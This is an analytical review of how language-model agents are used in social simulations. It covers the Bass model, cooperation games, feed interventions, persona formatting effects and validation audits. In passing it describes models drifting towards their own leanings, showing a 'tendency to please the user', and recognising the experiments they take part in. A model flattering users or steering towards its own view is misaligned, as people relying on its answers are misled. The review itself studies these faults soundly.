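The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, describes how a new product spreads. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, use it to examine what language-model agents add to a simulation. If *F* is the share of people who already own the product, then

new buyers per step = (*p* + *qF*) × (1 − *F*)

where *p* is the influence of advertising and other media, and *q* is the influence of people who already own it. In the agent-based version, a step often stands for a year. At each step, every agent without the product draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and buys if

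*x*₁ < *p* or *x*₂ < *q* × (neighbours who own it ÷ all neighbours).

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, an agent with four owners among its ten neighbours has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.94 = 7% chance of buying that year. Sales start slowly, speed up as the number of owners grows, and slow down again when few people are left to buy, so the share of owners follows an S-shaped curve.

All these agents share *p* and *q*, and they differ only in their neighbours. But a different kind of population can produce the same curve. Suppose people ignore each other, the price falls every year, and each person buys once it drops below a private limit. If a few people have high limits, most have middling ones and a few have low ones, the share of owners again follows an S-shaped curve. A modeller can choose the limits to match the Bass curve exactly. Sales records alone therefore cannot show whether real buyers are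 more like identical people who copy each other or different people who decide independently.

The difference matters when the company tries something new. Suppose it gives the product to a random 10% of people at launch. If people copy each other, first-year sales rise from 1% of the population to (0.01 + 0.15 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 2.25%. If they follow private limits, sales fall to 0.9%, because a tenth of the would-be buyers already have one.

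Modellers knew about this problem long before they had language models. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) repeats an older warning that matching the aggregate curve does not show that a model's individuals are right, although failing to match it can rule the model out.

### When one person changes the outcome

Individual differences sometimes decide the collective result, as in threshold models, where a person joins in once enough others have. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists these models among the classics of the field. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, then the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the second person's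 threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would protest alone.

If everyone had the average threshold, nobody would protest, so a model that left out the differences between people would not produce the protest. Similarly, a model that averaged Lorenz's open-minded and closed-minded agents would not produce their consensus. Premise 3 is right about cases like these.

However, such cases require more than a realistic amount of variety. The two crowds differ by one person, and their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. No survey or test of simulated users described in this report could distinguish them. The best a modeller can do is simulate many crowds with thresholds from the plausible range and count how often a protest forms.

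### Human-like totals from agents unlike humans

The cooperation game of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues shows how closely a simulation can match a total without matching the individuals. They copied a large experiment in which people repeatedly chose to cooperate with their network neighbours or defect. On a grid, 625 players had about four neighbours each. On an irregular network, 604 players had between 2 and 16. Players earned points from each neighbour. If both cooperated, each earned 7, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. The prompts called the choices "green" and "brown" to make it harder for the language model to recognise a famous game.

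Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the one closest to the human average on the grid, a version of Meta's Llama 4. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and was similar on both networks. The correlation over time between simulated and human cooperation was about 0.6 on each network.

Some of this agreement was easy to achieve. With nine models to choose from, one was fairly likely to come close to the human average, and players who ignored their neighbours would also cooperate equally on both networks. The early fall in cooperation is better evidence, because players with a constant chance of cooperating would not show it.

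The agents matched people less well as individuals. On the grid, their cooperation rates varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.069, compared with 0.170 for people. Giving agents random temperatures or short personas, such as being a student, made little difference, and the second-best model also varied too little.

The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people, even though they cooperated about as much. The researchers estimated how likely players were to cooperate, given their last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. For agents on the grid that had cooperated in the previous round, this probability typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. For agents that had defected, it moved in the opposite direction to people's as more neighbours cooperated.

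Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching totals may be enough to forecast a limited outcome under similar conditions, but not to predict how people respond to incentives or interventions. For example, the effect of adding a few players who always cooperate, in order to raise cooperation, would depend on how their neighbours reacted, and the agents got those reactions wrong.

The same study provides some support for premise 3. When coin-tossing agents replaced a fifth of the language-model agents, the collective trend changed too. On the irregular network, its correlation with the human trend rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and the correlation of round-to-round changes rose from 0.15 to 0.34. But when the links changed every round, the correlation with the human trend fell on both networks. The researchers also tried several shares and chose one fifth partly because it matched human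 fluctuations well. Adding variety therefore changed the collective trend but did not reliably bring it closer to the human one.

### From a pattern to an explanation

It is possible to multiply by sliding two sticks with logarithmic scales past each other, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues use this example, from the philosopher Carl Craver, to separate a simulation's ability to produce a pattern from its plausibility as an account of how the pattern arises. They propose a scale with four levels and illustrate it with a simulated social media platform:

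- At level 0, researchers let language-model agents post and reply, and see what happens.
- At level 1, they define polarisation as a measurable pattern, and the simulation produces it.
- At level 2, they propose a cause, for instance that users engage with posts they agree with and the feed promotes popular posts. They also state which part of the program stands for which part of the real platform.
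- At level 3, they add evidence, such as starting opinions from a survey, or a run with less promotion that shows whether polarisation falls as it did in earlier studies of real users.

A level 1 simulation might forecast polarisation on similar platforms. But the simulated polarisation could come from the prompts, the network, the feed or some combination, so the simulation gives no basis for predicting what a new feed algorithm would do.

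To reach level 2, a model must be based on a claim about causes that could turn out to be false. Identical agents that follow one rule can represent such a claim, so the individuals don't need to be lifelike. With language-model agents, the claim also includes the assumption that the training data contain the relevant patterns of human behaviour and that the persona brings them out.

Explicit rules do not guarantee a good explanation either. Zhao and colleagues cite critics who found that the Prisoner's Dilemma had largely failed to explain real social phenomena, despite more than 16,000 articles about it since 1960.

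### Novy and Stony discuss a gadget

Zeng and colleagues argue that language-model agents can be too human for this kind of explanation. In a thought experiment, they rebuild the Bass model with 100 language-model consumers, ranging from innovators like Novy, who loves new technology, to laggards like Stony, who is cautious and sticks to his habits. An advertiser or a list of prepared advertisements provides the media influence. The modeller then faces five dilemmas.

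The first concerns time. Each step in the model covers a year, but a conversation takes minutes. Either one chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of changing attitudes, or the modeller has to simulate a huge number of mostly trivial chats.

Novy and Stony might also chat about the weather and gossip, as friends do, and never mention the gadget. The modeller can limit the number of turns and tell them to discuss the gadget, but this suppresses the spontaneity that was the reason for using a language model.

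The third dilemma is how Stony should decide whether to buy the gadget. The easiest method is to have him count the friends who own it and compare its price with a limit. That works, but it makes the conversations pointless and turns the simulation back into a rule-based model. If the decision is to come from the conversations, the modeller has to build Stony a memory of past years.

The fourth problem is how firmly to hold Stony to his character. He should not buy the gadget just because Novy falsely tells him that he once saw it working. But over decades, he should be able to change his mind for good reasons, as real people do. A strict prompt may make him too stubborn, and a looser one may make him erratic.

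Finally, the modeller has to interpret the result. If the sales curve is too steep in the classical model, the modeller can lower *q* and run it again. The language-model version has no such parameter, so the modeller has to rewrite personas, memories or instructions by trial and error, and may never find out which of them made the curve steep.

Nobody has run this simulation. The dilemmas are not equally serious, because the first two arise only if the agents hold conversations. A modeller could instead ask for each agent's yearly decision in a single query, as Chopra and colleagues did for weekly decisions. Zeng and colleagues would reply that an agent given only a few numbers might as well follow a rule, but no simple rule would work if the query also included the text of an advertisement.

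### A sentence as an experimental control

Liu and colleagues offer a partial answer to the fifth dilemma. Their method, RePair, adds one sentence to every agent's profile and compares the result with a run that has the same setup except for that sentence. The sentence takes the place of a parameter such as *q*, but the modeller can only add, remove or reword it.

One of their simulations models a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where 30% of the residents are Black at the start. It runs for 20 half-year periods. The table shows the percentage of households that left per period, averaged over 12 combinations of language model and wording.

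| Sentence added | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Would rather live among one's own kind | 8.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Expects similar neighbours to leave soon | 10.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Wants children to grow up among different people | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

The second and third rows have similar gaps but different causes. A preference for one's own group mainly drove out White households. The expectation that neighbours would leave made more households from both groups leave, and sooner, on average in period 7 instead of period 11. The gap alone would not have revealed this difference. The comparison was informative even though every household received the same sentence.

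Records of what agents did can also rule out a plausible explanation. In another simulation, 16 agents received 20 credits per period, chose how many to put into a shared project, and then moved to a new group. Telling the agents that they tended to do what people around them were doing raised the average contribution from 5.9 to 7.7 credits. The initial rise can't have come from agents imitating each other's generosity, because contributions were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave.

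These experiments identify what influences language-model agents, but people may respond to different things. In a similar game where players could pay to punish one another, punishment kept contributions high among people. When Liu and colleagues told agents that they were willing to pay to make a point, the number of punishments more than tripled, but the share of decisions to contribute fell by 2.7 percentage points.

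### When the words are the mechanism

The case for abstraction is weaker when researchers want to study language. The *q* term in the Bass model depends on how many neighbours own a product, not on what they say about it. A model without words would leave out the cause if a product spread because of a memorable joke, or a rumour spread because it sounded like a warning from a friend.

Zeng and colleagues accept this and recommend language-model agents when meaning is central, conversations unfold at their natural pace, and stable roles matter more than long-term change. Their examples include mock trials, negotiations, persuasion and role-play for medical training. None of these requires the simulated people to occur in realistic proportions. A medical student can learn from one convincing anxious patient without knowing how common such patients are.

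Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*. They see practical value in using language models for interactive simulations and serious games, which people play to learn something, but have doubts about using them for explanation and prediction. They also warn that models trained to be harmless may avoid conflict and aggression even where these would be realistic. That would make some training exercises less useful too, since a trainee moderator would learn little from a forum where everyone stays polite.

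### Moving news up the feed

Premise 3 matters most in practice when a simulation tests an intervention, because a platform or a government may act on the result. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tested several ways to get people to engage with reliable news. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to run 15,000 agents, each with an age, gender, education level and generated name. They later removed the agents that never acted, which left 13,835.

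At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. A control group saw an ordinary feed with very little news. In the other groups, the program replaced two or four random posts with news. Of the groups that received two news posts, one saw them under celebrities' names and another saw them first and third in the feed.

| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
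|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two, under celebrity names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two, near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

The researchers compared only one of the simulation's results, the effect of adding news, with human data, which came from a YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024). The YouTube study measured which videos people watched, while the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows. To put the results on one scale, the researchers divided the rise in news's share of activity by the rise in its share of the feed, both in percentage points. The ratio was 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two extra news posts in their feeds and 1.11 for agents with four.

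This match is weaker than it looks. Agents that picked posts at random would score 1, because news's share of their actions would rise as much as its share of their feed. The score of 1.11 is closer to random choice than to the human result. That score also comes from the fairer comparison. Adding four posts raised the share of news by 9.9 points, which is much nearer to the 12.0 points in the YouTube study than the 4.9 points from adding two.

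The largest effect came from moving news up the feed, but no human study was available to check it. The effect probably has more to do with how a language model processes a prompt than with news. In the control group, agents acted on 85% of ordinary posts in first place but only 0.7% of those below tenth place. In the ordinary feed, news in first place drew about as many actions as other posts in first place, so promoting another kind of post would probably have had a similar effect.

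People also favour the top of a feed, but apparently much less. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of ten popular Reddit posts in different orders and asked them to choose one to three to read. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut its odds of selection by about 40%. A cut of that size would reduce an 85% chance to 77%, not to 0.7%. The comparison is rough, because the simulated feed was four times as long and participants had two minutes to look over ten posts, whereas people scrolling a real feed may never reach the twentieth.

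Still, the difference could change which intervention looks best. If moving two news posts to the top raised engagement by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7, it would produce about 0.38 actions per step, almost the same as adding four news posts without moving them.

The agents' personal differences hardly affected the results. The largest gap between education levels changed engagement with news by about 21%, whereas moving news to the top multiplied it by 60. The interventions also worked about equally well across ages, genders and education levels. The study can't show whether real people would respond just as uniformly or whether three demographic labels were not enough to make the agents respond differently.

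More realistic personas would not have fixed the news study's main weakness, which was how it represented the way agents read a feed. Li and Tao point out that many real interventions change what people see, what they can do or what they gain from doing it. A simulation that represents these things badly can find effects that don't exist or miss real ones, even if its individuals are convincing.

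The simulation is good enough to help choose which interventions to test on people. It gives some reason to expect that adding news increases engagement with news, and suggests that celebrity names are worth a trial. It does not justify telling a platform that position matters more than quantity, let alone four times as much. The researchers advise caution about the size of the position effect and propose separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. One way would be to label each post with its rank but shuffle the order in which the model reads the posts.

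## What can go wrong when language models stand in for people, and how it is tested

In the news study, the largest effect probably came from a post's position in the prompt, which real users never see. Language-model agents can mislead in several other ways that have little to do with the people they represent. Researchers have measured many of these errors, some of which rule-based agents cannot make.

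### A persona in prose or in bullet points

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other nothing. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to earn as much as possible, and the researchers changed only its layout. On GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph.

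Anyone using these agents to study how strategic people cooperate could reach opposite conclusions because of a formatting choice. That choice changed cooperation by 77 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 on DeepSeek-V3.2. Other changes mattered less. Presenting the game's history differently, for example, usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

A language model's output can depend on every part of its prompt, including parts a human reader would ignore. Ju and colleagues found in 2024 that even extra spaces could affect a simulation. They asked agents to imitate two classical opinion models, then measured how far each agent's new opinion was from the one the equation gave. Some prompts came close, but trivial rewording changed the size of the error. Most simulations have no equation that gives a correct answer for comparison, so the best available remedy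 is to run several equivalent wordings and report how much the results vary.

### Personas that cause the polarisation

Survey-based personas can create the pattern that a simulation is supposed to explain. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) based its agents on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. The survey asks people to rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. The researchers turned ratings of 90 or more into statements that the agent loves the group, and ratings of 10 or less into statements that it hates the group.

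The agents were too partisan even before they had interacted with anyone. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 15 points wider than in the survey answers of the respondents they represented. Every Democratic and Republican agent described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

The researchers then placed 500 agents on a simulated platform and removed political statements from the personas in stages. As in Michailidis and Santos's earlier simulation, full personas produced almost no cross-party ties. Removing the lists of loves and hates changed little. Removing party membership as well brought Republican agents' share of cross-party ties close to 21.5%, the rate in a real Twitter network of American state legislators. Democratic agents reached that rate only when the researchers also removed their past vote. The agents still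 had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of issues they cared about.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records people's views even on questions they rarely think about, but a persona turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. The agents remained just as divided by party when they were also given an unrelated passion, with half loving soccer and half hating it.

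No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks, so producing the right share of cross-party ties is not enough reason to adopt one. Removing the lists of loves and hates corrected the warmth gap but left the network segregated, while the version that gave Democrats realistic cross-party ties made the warmth gap too small. The real networks consisted of legislators or of people who follow politicians, so ordinary users may behave differently. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend removing statements from the persona to measure how much a conclusion depends on them, not to find a correct persona. They also ask researchers to publish the exact persona text and the thresholds behind it.

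### A pull towards agreement

Language-model agents can also be too agreeable. The best-known early evidence is *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang and colleagues, first released in 2023). According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026), the agents in that study moved towards accurate information, and so towards consensus, whatever persona they were playing. They split into lasting camps only when the prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

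Later studies suggest that the pull is towards the model's own leaning, whether or not it is accurate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents, and populations running on four of eight language models confidently adopted false claims. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pull a "topic bias", a view of the subject acquired in training. According to *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that models trained as assistants move towards consensus even without personas.

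In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, such a leaning can determine a whole group's final opinions. Suppose three agents start with opinions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the original formula, none of them can go above 0.4, because every new opinion is an average of opinions already in the group. But if the language model leans towards 0.9, and this leaning replaces each agent's initial opinion in the formula, all three will end up at 0.9, wherever they started. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that agents from some model families stayed within the range of their starting opinions, as the original formula predicts, while agents from others were drawn outside it.

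Telling agents to be biased restores disagreement, but the result may then come from the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated a published simulation of fake news whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. With that instruction, 56% of agents ended up believing the news, compared with 33% without it. The agents had been quoting the instruction in their reasoning. After it was removed, they often asked for independent verification, and nearly every simulated society rejected scientifically absurd news within five rounds, which real societies seldom do.

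Other remedies act directly on the agents' beliefs. The study of topic bias fine-tuned its agents on particular opinions, which shifted their leanings. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent an explicit belief that the modeller can set. In Reji's simulation of Irish attitudes to immigration, a language model writes the posts, while equations update each agent's attitude using numbers for openness and conformity. The last two designs control drift by taking some of the decision away from the language model, so they are partly rule-based.

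### Games the model has read about

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers use it to repeat. In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each choose a word and earn a reward if the words match. Simple rule-based agents eventually settle on one word without central coordination. Ashery and colleagues reported that language-model agents did so too. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that a model that had merely learned the game's outcome from its training data would produce the same evidence.

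In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues pointed out that a minority could overturn an established word in their simulations, although the textbook strategy is to keep using the word everyone else uses. They also argued that a model's ability to identify a game does not prove that it relies on training text about that game.

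The reply makes it less likely that the agents were carrying out a memorised strategy. It doesn't rule out recall, because researchers had published studies of committed minorities before these models existed. A stronger test uses a situation the model cannot have read about, such as the newly designed default experiment in which Peng and colleagues' twins showed no effect.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

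Even if a model hasn't memorized a study's result, it may infer what the researchers hope to find. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested this by giving six language models from 2026 the instructions from hundreds of published simulations. The models correctly identified the purpose 65% of the time, and about 84% of the time for games and social dilemmas.

These figures show that the models could recognise an experiment when asked, but don't show that they were thinking about it while playing a part. One of the repeated experiments gives more direct evidence. It tested social balance, the theory that friendships and enmities settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents cited the theory in their reasoning, and 61% of groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation, the figure was 34%. An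 agent whose two friends hated each other would often remark on the tension and keep both friends.

That is a large drop, though the paper overstates it by describing the balance as vanishing. The original finding held in another of the paper's five repetitions, where agents building a friendship network still produced a few very popular members when the researchers hid everyone's number of friends.

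Researchers can make an experiment harder for a model to recognise by asking indirect questions. For example, they might ask an agent to write freely about the other agents instead of classifying its opinion of each as positive or negative. *The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data should contain nothing about experiments devised later. Such a model would be little use for simulating a Twitter user, but it could help show whether an effect depends on training on modern social science.

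### When the model is replaced

A rule-based simulation from 1996 can still run if its code is available. Many language-model simulations depend on a model that a company hosts and can update or withdraw. Bisbee's survey study, in which ChatGPT's answers changed over time, illustrates the risk.

Replacing one language model with another can change a study's findings. A study using Ye and colleagues' game would find that layout has a very large effect with GPT-5.2 but almost none with DeepSeek-V3.2. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) criticises the common assumption that the prompt controls an agent's behaviour and the choice of model therefore doesn't matter. It compares models by fitting classical opinion equations to how each model's agents change their minds under the same conditions.

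Researchers can keep a copy of a downloadable model and continue using it if the developer withdraws it. They can also record the exact version and repeat the main result on a second model. However, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that most leading developers no longer released versions of their models from before assistant training, which may preserve more human variety.

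Many published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do not improve on every problem:

- Predictions of average effects have improved. Anthis and colleagues describe a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues in which the correlation between predicted and real experimental effects, corrected for measurement error, was no higher than 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, but 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.
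- Caricature remains. Michailidis and colleagues obtained their main results with GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, although in smaller simulations.
- Recognition may be getting worse. Older models identified 51% of experiments in the pilot for *The PIMMUR Principles*, compared with 65% for the 2026 models. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the difference may come from the choice of experiments.

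Models of about the same age differed greatly in how sensitive they were to layout, so waiting for a newer model does not remove the need to test the one in use.

### Why looking believable proves little

Larooij and Törnberg examined how 35 studies of interacting language-model agents checked their results. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective, and 15 of those offered no other kind. Subjective evidence included asking people whether an agent seems believable, asking a language model to judge, and observing that a result loosely resembles a known social pattern. The 20 studies that didn't rely solely on subjective evidence used at least some objective evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over classical modelling. A single person classified all the studies, so another person might have classified some borderline cases differently.

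A single reply or scene can be believable but give little evidence of how often something happens. Suppose a simulated user angrily leaves a forum after an argument. Readers may find this equally convincing whether 5% or 50% of users leave. A researcher who wants to know whether a new moderation policy drives people away needs to know what percentage leave.

Relying on people or language models as judges is a further weakness, because people often fail to spot artificial text and language models tend to favour their own output. Resemblance to a known pattern is also poor evidence if the model was trained on the studies that describe it. Validation can even rest on earlier judgements of believability. Affordable Generative Agents compared its agents' answers with those from Park and colleagues' earlier virtual town, which had itself been tested mainly for believability, and concluded that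 they were no less believable.

Objective evidence can also be irrelevant to a simulation's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation built to study feed algorithms. Showing that its posts have a realistic style would do little to validate it. Researchers would need to check what users share and follow after seeing different posts.

### What a convincing test requires

Larooij and Törnberg ask for evidence that matches the model's purpose, comes from real people and stays consistent across repeated runs. Most of the studies they reviewed ran their simulation only once.

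A robustness audit addresses the last of these demands. In Ye and colleagues' version, researchers first state their claim and list the design choices that might affect it. They separate choices that belong to the social situation, such as who follows whom, from choices that should make no difference, such as the layout of a persona. Then they vary both kinds and report what changes.

Ye and colleagues simulated a network of 100 users who held fixed views on regulating AI. When the starting network had the fewest ties between like-minded users, 46% of interactions were between users on the same side. A modest increase in such ties raised this to 54%. Real networks may work the same way, so this does not discredit the simulation, but the claim that an echo chamber forms applies only to some networks. If bullet points in the prompt had made the same difference, the finding would have been an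 artefact.

The audit should be stricter when more depends on the answer. An exploratory study might need only a few prompts, random seeds and models, while a recommendation to a platform or a government needs much more testing. Passing an audit doesn't make a simulation accurate. Layout had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, but the model could still have been consistently wrong about how people cooperate.

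*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations meant to tell us about human society. Its 2026 version applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have diverse backgrounds | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 93% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 84% |
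| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | The model cannot identify the experiment | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36% |

Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, clearly met all six. The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge.

Some of the scores are rough. A study passed the profile criterion if its agents had any one of six kinds of attribute, such as a personality or a role, so the high score shows that researchers usually write personas, not that the agents behave differently. Six language models judged the minimal control criterion, and they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 passed 73%. The models often treated personality traits as improper steering, whereas human experts considered them a legitimate way to make agents diverse.

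That disagreement is hard to settle because a persona that hates the other party adds diversity but also determines the outcome of a study of polarisation. *The PIMMUR Principles* makes the answer depend on the research question. Making most agents selfish is fine in a study of how selfish people share resources, but not in a study of how people in general share them.

The most direct test of accuracy is to compare a simulation with held-out human data, meaning results that appeared after the model's training ended, were not public, or had not yet been collected. Anthis and colleagues found only three studies in their review that used such data. They recommend publishing the simulation's predictions, along with forecasts by human experts, before collecting the human results. Otherwise researchers may report only the simulations that happened to work.

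### The record of rule-based models

Rule-based agents can't recognise an experiment, recall a published result or change when a company updates its software. Researchers can also read the rules and trace an odd result back to them. But the modeller has usually read the literature the language model was trained on, and may choose rules because they produce a famous pattern. The main difference is that readers can see the modeller's choices.

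Rules are also far cheaper and faster to test. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact ten times at each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run would cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 on the cheapest model and $100,000 on GPT-4.1. Their review gives half a million dollars for GPT-4.1, apparently by mistake. At the speeds Blando and colleagues reported for Schelling's model, 1,000 runs would take under two minutes with rules alone and about five days with their one language-model agent.

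Classical rule-based models do not have a good record of validation, even though testing them takes few resources. Many of their rules are based on intuition. Larooij and Törnberg recall that critics also found the models almost impossible to replicate, and that some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Ju and colleagues add that a single number for an opinion may not correspond to anything measurable in the real world. Reji cites reviews of opinion models that found far more theory than empirical work.

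Poledna and colleagues' model of Austria shows that modellers can do better, at least for economic totals. But a poorly tested set of rules is not a good standard, even if its workings are visible. Language-model agents that match such rules, like those in *SocioVerse2*, may still be unlike people.

### The optimists' case

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but think researchers can overcome them. They describe five challenges: too little diversity, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by nonhuman processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They argue that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the methods that could help.

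For the first three challenges, they suggest replacing bare demographic labels with interviews or people's own messages, fine-tuning on human data, and reducing the influence of assistant training. Some training meant to make an assistant fair can make it worse at simulating people. For example, a model that portrays half of chief executives as women will misrepresent large American companies, where about 90% of chief executives are men.

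They also propose asking the model to predict how people will respond instead of asking it to act as one of them. Hewitt and colleagues used such prompts in the largest test that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, which covered 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects, so they accounted for about 83% of the variation. But members of the public achieved 0.84, so many of the results were fairly easy to guess. The study did not report how well GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. GPT-4 was also substantially less accurate for particular groups than for the whole population.

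Anthis and colleagues are less specific about the last two challenges, for which they recommend better theories, repeated evaluation and using advances in AI. Later work supports parts of their programme. Interviews and fine-tuning made Park and colleagues' agents better at predicting people's attitudes, but improved their predictions of choices in economic games only a little.

For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for exploring ideas and for pilot studies, because researchers can catch mistakes when they go on to test real people. They suggest, for example, using pilot simulations to estimate how large an effect to expect. Park and colleagues later found that even their best-informed agents greatly exaggerated the effects, which is a reason not to rely on agents for such estimates.
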